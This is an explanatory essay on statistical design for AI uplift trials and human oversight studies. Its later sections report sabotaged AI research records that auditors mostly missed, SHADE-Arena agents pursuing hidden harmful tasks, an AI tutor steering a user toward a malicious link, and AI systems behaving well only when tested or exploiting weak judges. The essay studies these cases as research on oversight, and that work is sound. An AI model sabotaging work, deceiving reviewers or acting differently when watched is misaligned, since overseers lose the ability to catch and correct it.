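In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) draw a more radical conclusion from the same difficulties. After running a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, they argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure.

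Their ten participants had no laboratory experience. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. They had to make bacteria produce a particular protein, a three-day task that they could attempt twice:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Completed all three days on the first attempt** | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| **Completed all three days within two attempts** | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
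| **Laboratory test confirmed the protein** | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Experts helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time.

Romero-Severson and colleagues would rather record in detail what people do. They recommend dividing the work into segments that participants can attempt even after failing the previous one, counting the mistakes in each, and watching how people use the AI. During early preparations, for instance, they saw a version of ChatGPT with voice and video repeatedly tell volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Recording only successes and failures would have missed this. The observation also suggested a possible safeguard, which is for models to refuse to give detailed instructions for operating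 laboratory equipment.

They are right about what researchers should record. Hong and colleagues learned more from the steps participants reached, and from their conversations with the models, than from the nine completions. But this is no reason to give up testing. If people differ greatly, a study needs more participants, assigned at random, and an uncertainty interval that reflects their differences. A detailed description of five people can explain what happened to them, but other people may behave quite differently.

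Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a study of a very persistent attacker might start with at least 100 people using AI, to catch successes that occur about 1% of the time. With 100 people, there is a 37% chance of seeing no such success. To reduce that chance to 5%, a study would need about 300 people.

Description without a large control group can also mislead. In Active Site's trial, 69% of the untrained people given AI grew human cells, as did 55% of the control group, who had only the internet. An observer who saw only the AI group might have called the models dangerous. Expert judgement could not have replaced the comparison, because forecasters had expected AI to more than double the completion rate. Righetti says that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. It also gave later trials a baseline for what novices can do without AI, which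 experts had previously disagreed about.

Finally, Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. Companies do, because they have to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Instead of basing that decision on whether a p-value is below 0.05, a company could decide beforehand how large an increase in successes would require stronger safeguards, then check whether the trial's interval excludes an increase that large. It would also do better to choose a main outcome that more people reach, such as the furthest step completed, and keep the detailed records alongside it.

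### Developers' own trials

AI companies also run uplift trials. Anthropic's April 2026 system card, the safety report published with a model, lists two for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, reports that virology trial participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 in a condition where Mythos Preview worked as an agent.

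That is a far bigger difference than Active Site found, though the models were almost a year newer. The trial apparently scored protocols rather than laboratory work, so it may have tested the information a model can supply more than a person's manual skill. The weight the averages deserve also depends on the number of participants, how much they differed and how many protocols they worked on. If everyone worked on the same protocol, the trial would have the same problem as Active Site's study, which used a single workflow, however many people took part.

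Readers of system cards often lack such details. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that it is often hard to tell from a card whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they answered multiple-choice questions or planned a whole project. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Anthropic's earlier trial for Claude 4 as a useful test that becomes less useful if outsiders can't examine its methods. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, for commercial or security reasons. Some details could help an attacker, but the number of participants and the width of an interval are unlikely to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends showing the sensitive parts to an independent body, which can then vouch for them publicly.

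In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reaches both conclusions about that model too, because it was similar to Mythos 5.1 across a range of evaluations and has weaknesses that would limit its ability to stand in for an expert.

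Another trial with novices could show whether Anthropic was right to assume CB-1, and whether the safeguards it added are stricter than necessary. It would provide little evidence about CB-2, because testing that would require experts working on unsolved problems. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting these trials with experts now, but expects them to be much harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

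## People checking AI output with AI help

Researchers can use an oversight evaluation designed like a reader study to measure how often people notice that a model has made a mistake or misbehaved. Uplift trials don't measure this. The aid in these evaluations is usually another AI system's opinion.

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining people's judgement with an AI's. In rater assistance, the reviewer sees the AI's comments and then decides. In hybridization, the person and the AI judge separately, and a rule determines whose answer to use for each case. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested both in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*.

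Their cases were 1,886 questions from nine existing collections. Some tested factual or expert knowledge, and others were about long stories. Another 306 were transcripts for which the reviewer had to say whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The researchers recruited 420 people who were not experts in the subjects through Prolific, an online platform, and paid them £15 an hour to answer about 18 questions each. They worked without the researchers' AI help but could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. It answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

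### When a pair beats both of its members

Xu and colleagues set aside one collection that was too easy for the AI and used some of the other questions to tune their rules. That left 952 questions for the test. This table counts the answer that most people gave to each question:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 390 | 85 |
| **People wrong** | 266 | 211 |

People got 475 questions right (49.9%) and the AI got 656 right (68.9%). A pair would need 476 right answers to do better than people alone (augmentation) and 657 to do better than both people and the AI (complementarity). If every reviewer copied the AI, accuracy would rise by 19 percentage points even though the reviewers contributed nothing.

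To achieve complementarity, reviewers have to gain more on the 85 questions that only they got right than they lose on the 266 that only the AI got right. Suppose they saw the AI's answers and correctly overruled it on 40 of the 85, but wrongly overruled it on 50 of the 266. Together, the reviewers and the AI would get 646 questions right, far more than the reviewers alone but ten fewer than the AI alone.

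Augmentation is a sensible endpoint for a hospital where a radiologist will read every scan anyway. A developer deciding whether to add human reviewers to an automated check needs the stricter standard, because the reviewers are useful only if they catch something the check misses.

A perfect rule for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's would have got 741 questions right, or 77.8%. Xu and colleagues tried rules based on how confident the AI and the people were, and the best got about 660 right, four more than the AI alone. The AI was usually confident even on the 85 questions that only people got right, so the rule chose the person's answer on only nine of them. On the transcripts of possible misbehaviour, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right (AUC about 0.5). These transcripts made up a fifth of all the test questions but a third of the 85.

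The study was also too small to detect a gain as slight as 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues estimate that it had about a 5% chance of doing so, which is no better than the usual false positive rate. They had planned it around an earlier fact-checking experiment, in which a hybrid scored 89.3%, the AI alone 87.7% and people alone 80.6%.

On average, the pairs in *AutoAnalysis* achieved augmentation but not complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues report average effects rather than how often pairs reached each standard, so a developer can't use their review to estimate how likely complementarity is. They attribute about 94% of the variation in the complementarity results to real differences between experiments rather than chance. Pairs did better by both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. People recruited from online work platforms, like those in Xu and colleagues'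 study, gained less from AI than other participants. These comparisons are exploratory because experiments that differ in one respect usually differ in others.

### Showing reviewers the AI's two best answers

Xu and colleagues tested rater assistance on questions where the AI had been least confident. For each question, 46 new participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, and then gave their own. On 122 of these questions, their accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for people without this help and 37.7% for the AI alone.

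This looks like complementarity, but most of the gain came on questions that the AI had already got right alone:

| | Without the AI's answers | With them | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right (46 questions)** | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 (5.8 to 29.0) |
| **AI wrong (76 questions)** | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 (−2.2 to 12.7) |

With three people answering each question, there were 366 answers in each condition. The percentages imply that help added 36 correct ones, 24 of them on questions that the AI had got right. Reviewers adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they had only a limited ability to tell the difference. When the AI was wrong, those who adopted a suggestion were right 22% of the time and those who rejected it 29% of the time. (Adopting could still pay off because the second suggestion was sometimes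 correct.)

Xu and colleagues conclude that reviewers relied too much on the AI. The adoption rates support this better than the p-values. One gain is statistically significant and the other is not, but that doesn't show that the gains differ. They are about 12 points apart, with a 95% interval for the difference from roughly −2 to 26. Based on their width, the published intervals also appear to have been calculated as if all answers were independent, although each question had three answers and each person with AI help gave about a dozen.

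The margin over the AI alone is too small to show complementarity. The AI's score is based on its most common answer over 20 attempts, so the fairest comparison uses the most common human answer too. By that measure, people got 43 of the 122 questions right without the suggestions and 47 with them, while the AI alone got 46 (37.7%). The AI that wrote the suggestions could search the web and run calculations, whereas the AI alone apparently had to answer from memory. With the same tools, the AI alone might have scored higher.

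Suggestions helped most when they were easy to check, for instance when they pointed the reviewer to the relevant part of a long story. They did harm when checking was tedious and a wrong suggestion offered a shortcut. People also tended to favour the first suggestion over the second, even when the second was right.

The researchers tried another form of help with 59 other participants. An AI assistant split each question into about nine smaller ones, passed those it was unsure of to a person, and combined all the answers. This worked for questions that required looking up several separate facts. But overall accuracy was 26.3%, slightly below that of people without help, and the method got all 17 questions about suspicious behaviour wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The assistant produced ten smaller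 questions, all about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

### Nurses with accurate and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, designed an experiment to show what happens when the AI aid is wrong. Their method, Joint Activity Testing, measures how people and AI perform together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and reports the results for each level separately.

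*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten intensive-care patients. They worked with no AI help, with a predicted chance of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. They rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. A good assessor would give high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

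*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages are relative to how well people distinguished emergencies without AI. For example, if participants without AI rated emergency patients three points higher than other patients, a 100% loss would erase that three-point difference.

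An average could easily hide this. Suppose the AI gives its best predictions for 19 patients in 20, improving performance by 60%, and a badly misleading one for the last, worsening it by 110%. The average improvement is still more than 50%, so a hospital that saw only the average would not know that the AI made performance worse for one patient in 20.

Nurses working alone easily handled some of the cases on which the AI struggled, which suggested that the nurses and the AI would complement each other. But once the nurses saw a misleading prediction, they got those cases wrong too. Adding the notes to the prediction made little difference, even when the highlighted data contradicted it. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over the person alone in experiments where the AI's output included explanations. Explanations may therefore help in other settings, but a developer can't assume that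 they will keep a wrong answer from misleading reviewers.

The experiment had many readers but few cases. If all 462 people saw the same ten patients, the results for the most misleading predictions may depend on one or two of those patients. A different patient might have had symptoms so obvious that no prediction could have distracted the nurses.

### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

Reviewers might be harder to mislead if a second AI challenged the first. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer, which may be right or wrong, and the person can question the AI.

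*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

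| | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| **Consultancy** | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

Part of the improvement after debate is due to a low starting point, since accuracy began at 41% and random guessing between two statements would give 50%. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. With groups of that size, the difference of about nine points in final accuracy has a 95% interval from roughly −6 to 24, so these figures alone don't establish that debate leads to better final answers.

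*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment, provides clearer evidence. People judging claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy (p < 0.01), although the two groups had started within two points of each other.

Even if debate does help people, the results are far from complementarity. When Carro and colleagues put their statements to five commercial language models without any debate, the models were right about 84% to 93% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to debate, which is meant for situations where nobody can take the AI's own answer on trust. But it shows that people who do better with help than without it may still be much less accurate than an available AI.

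### Long records of AI research

A reviewer of an AI agent's work may have to check weeks of research rather than one answer. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, tested this kind of review with ten new research projects. An expert at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, stood in for the AI. The expert did each project honestly, then again while trying to reach a wrong conclusion. This produced ten honest records and 12 sabotaged ones, each with a final report, all the code and a log of the work.

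The readers were 25 auditors with varying experience of AI research. They completed 104 audits, three to six per record, and no auditor saw two versions of the same project. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time and two reports by Claude Opus 4.8. They could also use other AI systems and run their own experiments. They estimated how likely sabotage was and submitted up to five guesses about what was wrong.

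The AUC was 0.59, little better than guessing. If every record rated at 54% or more had counted as sabotaged, auditors would have caught 51% of the sabotage and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest work. With a cutoff of 30%, they would have caught 82% of the sabotage but wrongly flagged 73% of the honest work.

Shenoy and colleagues treated both auditors and projects as random, so they estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both and recalculating the AUC. The 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 0.77, so auditors like these could be useless or moderately good at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones. Part of this uncertainty comes from having only ten projects, and adding auditors alone would not remove that part.

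The evidence that auditors missed specific problems is stronger. The sabotaged records contained 33 separate flaws, 16 of which no auditor noticed. On average, an auditor who received a record with a given flaw had about a 17% chance of fully identifying it. Auditors often missed different flaws, so taking the best answers from two auditors instead of one raised the average identification score, which gives half credit for partial answers, from 21.9% to 33.9%. This assumes that someone could pick the right diagnosis from both auditors' lists, which may be the hardest part.

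AI systems working alone did somewhat better, although they could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37.1% for identifying flaws and had an AUC of 0.73, but the intervals for its advantage over people include zero. Auditors could use only AI released by June 2026, so their assistants were probably weaker than the models that outscored them. The researchers did not test auditors without AI help, so nobody knows whether the help made them better or worse.

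A reviewer who is given more of the record may also need it organised. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers a program's code and the full log of how a coding agent had written it. The reviewers found 25.9% of the known problems, compared with 23.0% from the code alone. A version of the log that organised the evidence raised this to 30.4%. People might gain more from such summaries because they can't read thousands of lines as quickly as an AI can, but they would also depend on the summary including what matters.

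### When misconduct is rare

Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors that half the records were sabotaged. Serious misconduct should be much rarer in practice, so a much larger share of alarms would be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 research projects are sabotaged, and auditors catch 51% of these while accusing 31% of the honest ones. They would flag 51 sabotaged projects and 3,069 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms would be right. Even if they accused only 1% of honest projects, about two thirds of their alarms would still be false.

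Reviewers may also work differently when almost every output is innocent. Radiologists called more women back when cancer was more common in a study, so auditors who expect sabotage half the time may be more suspicious than they would be at work. Researchers could tell reviewers that misconduct is rare, but they would then need an enormous number of honest cases to make that true. If one output in 10,000 contained serious misconduct, they would have to collect about a million outputs to expect 100 cases of it, and they would still need a way to recognise those cases.

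### Planted errors as a reference standard

A biopsy can usually settle whether a suspicious area on a mammogram is cancer, but there may be nobody who knows whether the conclusion of a long piece of AI research is right, or whether a mistake in it was deliberate. Researchers therefore plant errors themselves, so that they know which cases are positive and exactly what is wrong with them.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) planted 500 errors in working software so that it no longer did what its documentation described. Each altered program had to pass all its existing tests but fail a new one written to detect that change, which confirmed that the error was real and that the existing tests would not reveal it. Two rounds of human review ended in agreement on 93.6% of the descriptions of what had changed. The researchers used these cases to test AI reviewers,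 but they could also test people with them.

Planted errors may still be easier or harder to find than real ones. One person did all the sabotage in Shenoy and colleagues' study, so the results partly reflect that person's habits and skill. The saboteur also knew the honest result before starting the sabotaged version, an advantage an AI system might not have. But the saboteur had to sabotage every assigned project, including those where sabotage was difficult. The researchers found suggestive evidence that auditors identified fewer flaws when the saboteur could choose which projects to attack.

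Cases without planted errors are also a problem, because they may contain unplanted mistakes. An auditor who finds a real flaw in an "honest" project is marked down for a false alarm, as could happen to the dentists in Overjet's study. Shenoy and colleagues reduced this risk by telling auditors to ignore honest errors too small to change the main conclusion, but honest researchers can also make errors large enough to change it.

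Labels can also measure the wrong thing. Xu and colleagues took some of their transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test that gives an AI agent an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one. They labelled a transcript deceptive if the agent completed both tasks and innocent if it completed only the ordinary one. An agent that tried to do harm and failed would count as innocent, and a reviewer who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. People judged 42% of these transcripts correctly, and the AI judged 58% correctly. Since 71 of the 106 transcripts were labelled deceptive, someone who called every transcript suspicious would have scored about 67%. Better labels might considerably change how accurate both people and AI appear.

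Reviewers may also learn to recognise how researchers made the cases. For another collection, Xu and colleagues created innocent conversations by cutting deceptive ones short and having a different language model write the rest. A reviewer could have noticed the change in style without understanding what made the other conversations deceptive. Researchers can guard against this by making equally extensive but harmless changes to the innocent cases.

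Real errors are a useful check on planted ones. Sun and colleagues also collected 100 real coding sessions and used the user's later complaints, or lack of them, to help decide whether the agent had made a choice it should have raised with the user. This resembles following women after a mammogram to see who develops cancer. The method can reveal kinds of error that researchers would not have thought to plant, but it misses errors that users never noticed, which are the ones developers most need reviewers to catch.

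### Systems that respond to being tested

A tumour looks the same to a radiologist in a study as in the clinic, but an AI system might behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Bridgers and colleagues argue that a system aware of its situation could act differently in use than it did in training, or learn to deceive its reviewers. They were replying to a critic who suggested that a sufficiently capable AI could predict people's judgements and so make actual human review unnecessary.

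A study of an AI system's ordinary output could find no misconduct if the system behaves well only while researchers are watching. Planted errors give reviewers something to find, but a study that uses them measures how well reviewers catch the person or system that planted them. Shenoy and colleagues used a human expert as the saboteur because current models can't carry out every research task alone and don't appear to sabotage research unprompted. Their results would apply to a future AI only if its sabotage were about as hard to detect as the expert's.

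The system could also learn what its reviewers tend to miss. If developers train a model on reviewers' approval, they reward it both for correct work and for mistakes that reviewers overlook. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI debaters trained with a weaker AI as their judge became better at mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Reviewers who caught 80% of errors before such training might catch far fewer afterwards, even if they were just as careful.

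This undermines the assumption that the cases in an MRMC study represent the cases readers will meet later. If a system's behaviour depends on who is reviewing it, or on whether it recognises a test, the later cases come from a different population, and adding readers or cases to the study won't correct the estimate. Researchers could repeat the study after each round of training, with new experts planting errors each time, to learn whether reviewers were getting worse at catching the planted errors. But they could still miss a system that behaved differently only outside the study.

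## Which parts of the design carry over to frontier AI, and which do not

An MRMC study produces a useful average only under certain conditions. The readers and cases have to resemble the people and cases that the conclusion is about, and someone has to be able to mark the answers. Comparing readers with themselves works best if they can judge each case twice while the product stays the same. Finally, the decision has to depend on the average over readers. Reader studies of medical images come closest to meeting all of these conditions:

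| Condition | Reader studies of scans | Mammography software in clinics | Biology questions and software work | Eight-week laboratory trial | People checking AI output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defined reader population** | Yes: qualified clinicians | Yes: the clinics' radiologists | Partly: people willing to take part | Partly: novices, who may not resemble attackers | Yes, if a developer tests its own reviewers |
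| **Sampled cases** | Usually, with extra positive cases | Yes: women who came for screening | Partly: chosen question sets or developers' own tasks | No: one workflow | Partly: real outputs with planted errors |
| **Reference standard** | Biopsy, follow-up or experts | Cancers diagnosed later | Known answers, or time taken | Mostly laboratory instruments | The planted errors |
| **Repeatable readings** | Yes, after some weeks | No: usually one reading | No | No | Only for short outputs |
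| **Stable product** | Yes | No: updates over the years | No: new models arrived | No: new models arrived | Yes, unless the AI reacts to being tested |
| **Average as endpoint** | Suitable | Suitable | Suitable for productivity, weak for misuse | Weak for misuse | Suitable for ordinary errors, weak for sabotage |

### Uplift and oversight fail in different places

An uplift study of ordinary work can meet most of the conditions. A company can sample programmers from a list of its staff and tasks from its own backlog, so both samples can represent real populations. A programmer can't repeat a task as if it were new, but researchers can have each programmer do some tasks with AI and different ones without it, although this makes the results less precise.

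Sampling is harder in studies of misuse, because nobody has a list of the people who might try to build a weapon or of the routes they might take. Researchers can still treat participants and tasks as random in the analysis. The resulting interval applies to people and tasks like those in the study, and whether attackers resemble them is a matter of judgement. The method is worth using because an interval that ignores variation among people or among tasks is too narrow even for people and tasks like those studied.

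Oversight evaluations fit the design better. A developer knows who its reviewers are and can draw cases from the records of its own AI agents. Reviewers can judge a short output twice. The main weakness is that researchers usually have to plant the errors. This limitation is much like enrichment in radiology when the errors are ordinary mistakes, but it is more serious for deliberate sabotage, because an AI system might choose the kind of flaw that reviewers miss.

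### A hypothetical study with 1,200 reader–case pairs

Suppose a developer wants to know how much an AI assistant improves people's accuracy at a task, and has the budget for 1,200 reader–case pairs, each judged once with the assistant and once without. The developer could recruit 12 readers and give them 100 cases, or 120 readers and give them ten.

For each reader-case pair, the difference in accuracy is 1 if the assistant turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the variance of this difference has three parts: 0.004 for readers, 0.04 for cases and 0.30 for the remainder. With these invented figures, the true gain has a standard deviation of about six percentage points across readers and 20 across cases, and the assistant changes whether the answer is right in roughly a third of pairs.

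The three-part formula from the hospital example gives the following results, with variances in squared percentage points:

| | 12 readers, 100 cases | 120 readers, 10 cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader part** | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| **Case part** | 4.0 | 40.0 |
| **Remainder** | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Standard error** | 3.1 points | 6.5 points |
| **95% margin** | ± 6.1 points | ± 12.8 points |
| **95% margin if the analyst treats all pairs as independent** | ± 3.3 points | ± 3.3 points |

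An analyst who treats the pairs as independent would calculate the same interval for both designs, since each has 1,200 pairs. If the measured gain were five points, that interval would be about 2 to 8, and the analyst would conclude that the assistant helps. The correct interval would be −1 to 11 for the first design and −8 to 18 for the second.

These margins all use 1.96 standard errors. With only ten cases to estimate the case variance, the developer should use about 2.3, which widens the second margin to about 15 points. Recruiting more readers would hardly help, because ten cases would leave a margin of more than 12 points even with unlimited readers.

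Real studies resemble the second design. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) had 112 people answer the same nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Each person could search the manual directly or ask an AI assistant that retrieved passages from it. People with the assistant did significantly better than the assistant alone. But all nine questions came from one manual, so the study offers little evidence about how large the advantage would be for other documents. It also had no group that used only the manual, so it can't show whether the assistant helped people or whether people made up for the assistant's mistakes.

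### Planning an oversight study

A developer could use the design with 12 readers and 100 cases for an oversight evaluation, for example to test whether an AI-written report on each piece of code helps reviewers find hidden flaws.

The developer draws 12 reviewers at random from its team and 100 pieces of code from its agents' recent work. If each judgement takes half an hour, judging every piece both with and without the report takes each reviewer 100 hours. Dividing the reviewers and the code into two blocks would halve that time and widen the margin only from 6.1 to 6.9 points. Each reviewer would still see 25 flawed and 25 sound pieces, enough for a usable AUC by the rule Gallas and colleagues suggest. If these 12 people are the whole team, the developer can treat them as fixed, and the margin in the undivided design would then be 5.0 points.

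Reviewers will have the report from the start in their normal work, so a crossover design fits. Each reviewer judges half of the code with the report and half without it, then swaps at least four weeks later without being told the answers in between. But a security flaw may be easier to remember than a shadow on a mammogram, and a reviewer who learned of it from the report would carry that knowledge into the unaided reading. The developer can check for this in a pilot by having reviewers judge some code twice without the report. If they do much better the second time, each reviewer should judge each piece of code only once, with the report for a random half. That design needs more readings to be equally precise.

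For each piece of code, the reviewer decides whether to block it, rates how suspicious it is from 0 to 100, and describes any flaw. The blocking decisions give sensitivity and specificity. With 50 flawed and 50 sound pieces, accuracy is the average of the two, and the gain in accuracy can be the primary endpoint. The ratings give an AUC as a secondary endpoint. The developer should also report how often reviewers blocked flawed code for the right reason.

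With a standard error of 3.1 points, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about nine points. If a smaller gain would matter, the developer needs a larger study.

The developer should also score the AI alone on the same 100 pieces of code, to test for complementarity, and give separate results for the pieces the AI's report gets right and those it gets wrong. If the report is wrong on 20 of the 100 pieces, the margin of error for those 20 is about 12 points. Choosing code so that the report is wrong on half the pieces reduces that margin to about eight points.

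The FDA advises companies against choosing cases based on how their software performed on them. Here, however, the developer would deliberately include a disproportionate number of cases where the AI failed, and would then have to give those cases less weight to estimate the average effect in practice.

The reference standard would be planted flaws that a test can confirm, like those in Sun and colleagues' study. Ten people would plant five flaws each, and the analysis should treat these people as a random factor too. They would also make harmless changes of similar size to the other 50 pieces. Experts outside the reviewing team would then check those 50 pieces for real flaws.

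Fifty sound pieces are too few to measure a very low rate of false alarms. A reviewer who blocked none of them could still have a long-run false alarm rate of nearly 6%. If one output in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, that reviewer would raise about 60 false alarms for every flawed output. The developer could add several hundred sound pieces and have each reviewer judge only some of them.

### Crossed random-effects models

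Psychologists came to the same idea through their own experiments. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticised researchers who tested people on a small set of words and then drew conclusions about language in general. They had treated people as random but words as fixed. Clark recommended combining two tests. One, F₁, treats only people as random, and the other, F₂, treats only words as random:

**min F′ = (F₁ × F₂) ÷ (F₁ + F₂)**

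In the hypothetical study with 12 readers and 100 cases, a gain of eight points would give an F₁ of 11.0 and an F₂ of 9.8, so Clark's min F′ would be 5.2. The F statistic that treats both readers and cases as random would be 6.5. Min F′ is more cautious because the remaining variance enters both tests and is therefore counted twice. The pseudovalue method from radiology corrects for this by subtracting that variance once.

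In 2012, Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny showed that social psychologists were making the same mistake with stimuli such as photographs of faces. They recommended a single model in which people and stimuli are both random. Statisticians call the two factors crossed if different people see the same stimuli. For a study in which people either succeed or fail at tasks, such a model can take this form:

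**log-odds of success = μ + βA + Pⱼ + Tₖ + A(pⱼ + tₖ)**

*A* is 1 if the person has AI and 0 otherwise, and β is the average effect of AI. Pⱼ is person *j*'s general skill, and Tₖ is how easy task *k* is. pⱼ and tₖ are how much the effect of AI differs from the average for person *j* and for task *k*. Their variances correspond to the reader and case variances in an MRMC study, but on the log-odds scale.

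This model suits long tasks because it doesn't need anyone to do the same task twice. Some people can do three tasks and others 20, and the analyst can include participants' experience or a forecast of how long each task will take as variables. In studies of speed, the outcome is the logarithm of the time taken. MRMC methods are better when accuracy is measured by AUC, which can't be calculated from a single task. Statisticians have also tested them for studies with few readers.

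To estimate how AI's effect varies between tasks, the statistical model still needs data from several people on each task, some with AI and some without. METR's first trial lacked this overlap because only one developer did each task. The model also can't make up for having very few tasks, such as the five in Active Site's trial.

Defence testers also use mixed-effects models. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes how these models account for differences between test days when real operators carry out realistic missions, so that the results can apply beyond the few days observed.

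Statisticians have applied the distinction between fixed and random cases to AI benchmarks, which are sets of questions for testing models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on similar ones.

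NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company could then correctly say that its model beat another on the benchmark without having shown that the model would do better on new questions.

The summary also shows that similar average scores can come with different patterns of variation. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about tables of data and the other about logical validity. Compared with the logic questions, the models answered the same table question more consistently when it was repeated, but their scores varied more from one table question to another. Repeating each question more often would therefore help more with the logic set, and adding new questions would help more with the table set.

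On a benchmark of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted which questions the models got wrong. If that holds for other tasks, researchers who want to choose cases on which an AI assistant will fail have to run the assistant on the cases first, because they can't rely on people's sense of difficulty.

These benchmark models have no human participants. Adding a term for each person and one for how much AI helps that person would turn them into models for uplift studies.

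### The average user and the most capable ones

The most important limit for misuse is that an MRMC study's endpoint is the average gain across readers, while a few people could be responsible for most of the danger. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It lists the possibility that a small number of people could cause disproportionate harm as one of the features that can contribute to a systemic risk.

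Suppose participants get a score from 0 to 100 for a plan, and only plans above 90 would work. Scores follow a normal distribution:

| | Average | Standard deviation | People per 10,000 above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | 50 | 15 | 38 |
| **With model A, which adds five points for everyone** | 55 | 15 | 98 |
| **With model B, which helps the strongest people and misleads the weakest** | 50 | 20 | 228 |

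Model B produces more than twice as many workable plans as model A, and six times as many as people produce without AI. But a study that compared only averages would find a gain from model A and none from model B.

The average is more informative when the outcome is success or failure, as in Active Site's trial, because it is then the share of people who succeed, and rare successes count in full. But this share describes people like the participants. Real attackers may be more skilled or more persistent, and they can choose the route on which AI helps them most, whereas a study averages over the routes researchers selected.

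One reply is to recruit experts. If researchers define the readers as trained virologists, for example, the same analysis estimates the average gain for virologists. A developer can then combine the groups:

**extra successes = Σ (number of people in a group who would try × increase in their chance of success)**

Suppose 1,000 novices and ten experts would attempt a task, and AI raises each novice's chance of success by 1 in 10,000 and each expert's by 1 in 50. AI then adds 0.1 expected successes among the novices and 0.2 among the experts, although there are 100 times as many novices. A random sample of 100 people from the combined group would include about one expert, so researchers should recruit and analyse experts separately.

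This reply works for groups that researchers can define and recruit. It supports running crossover studies with experts, whose skill varies so much that comparing each expert with themselves is especially useful. But no trial can measure how many people in each group would try, which the calculation depends on heavily. An average over experts can also hide how well the best of them perform, just as an average over novices can.

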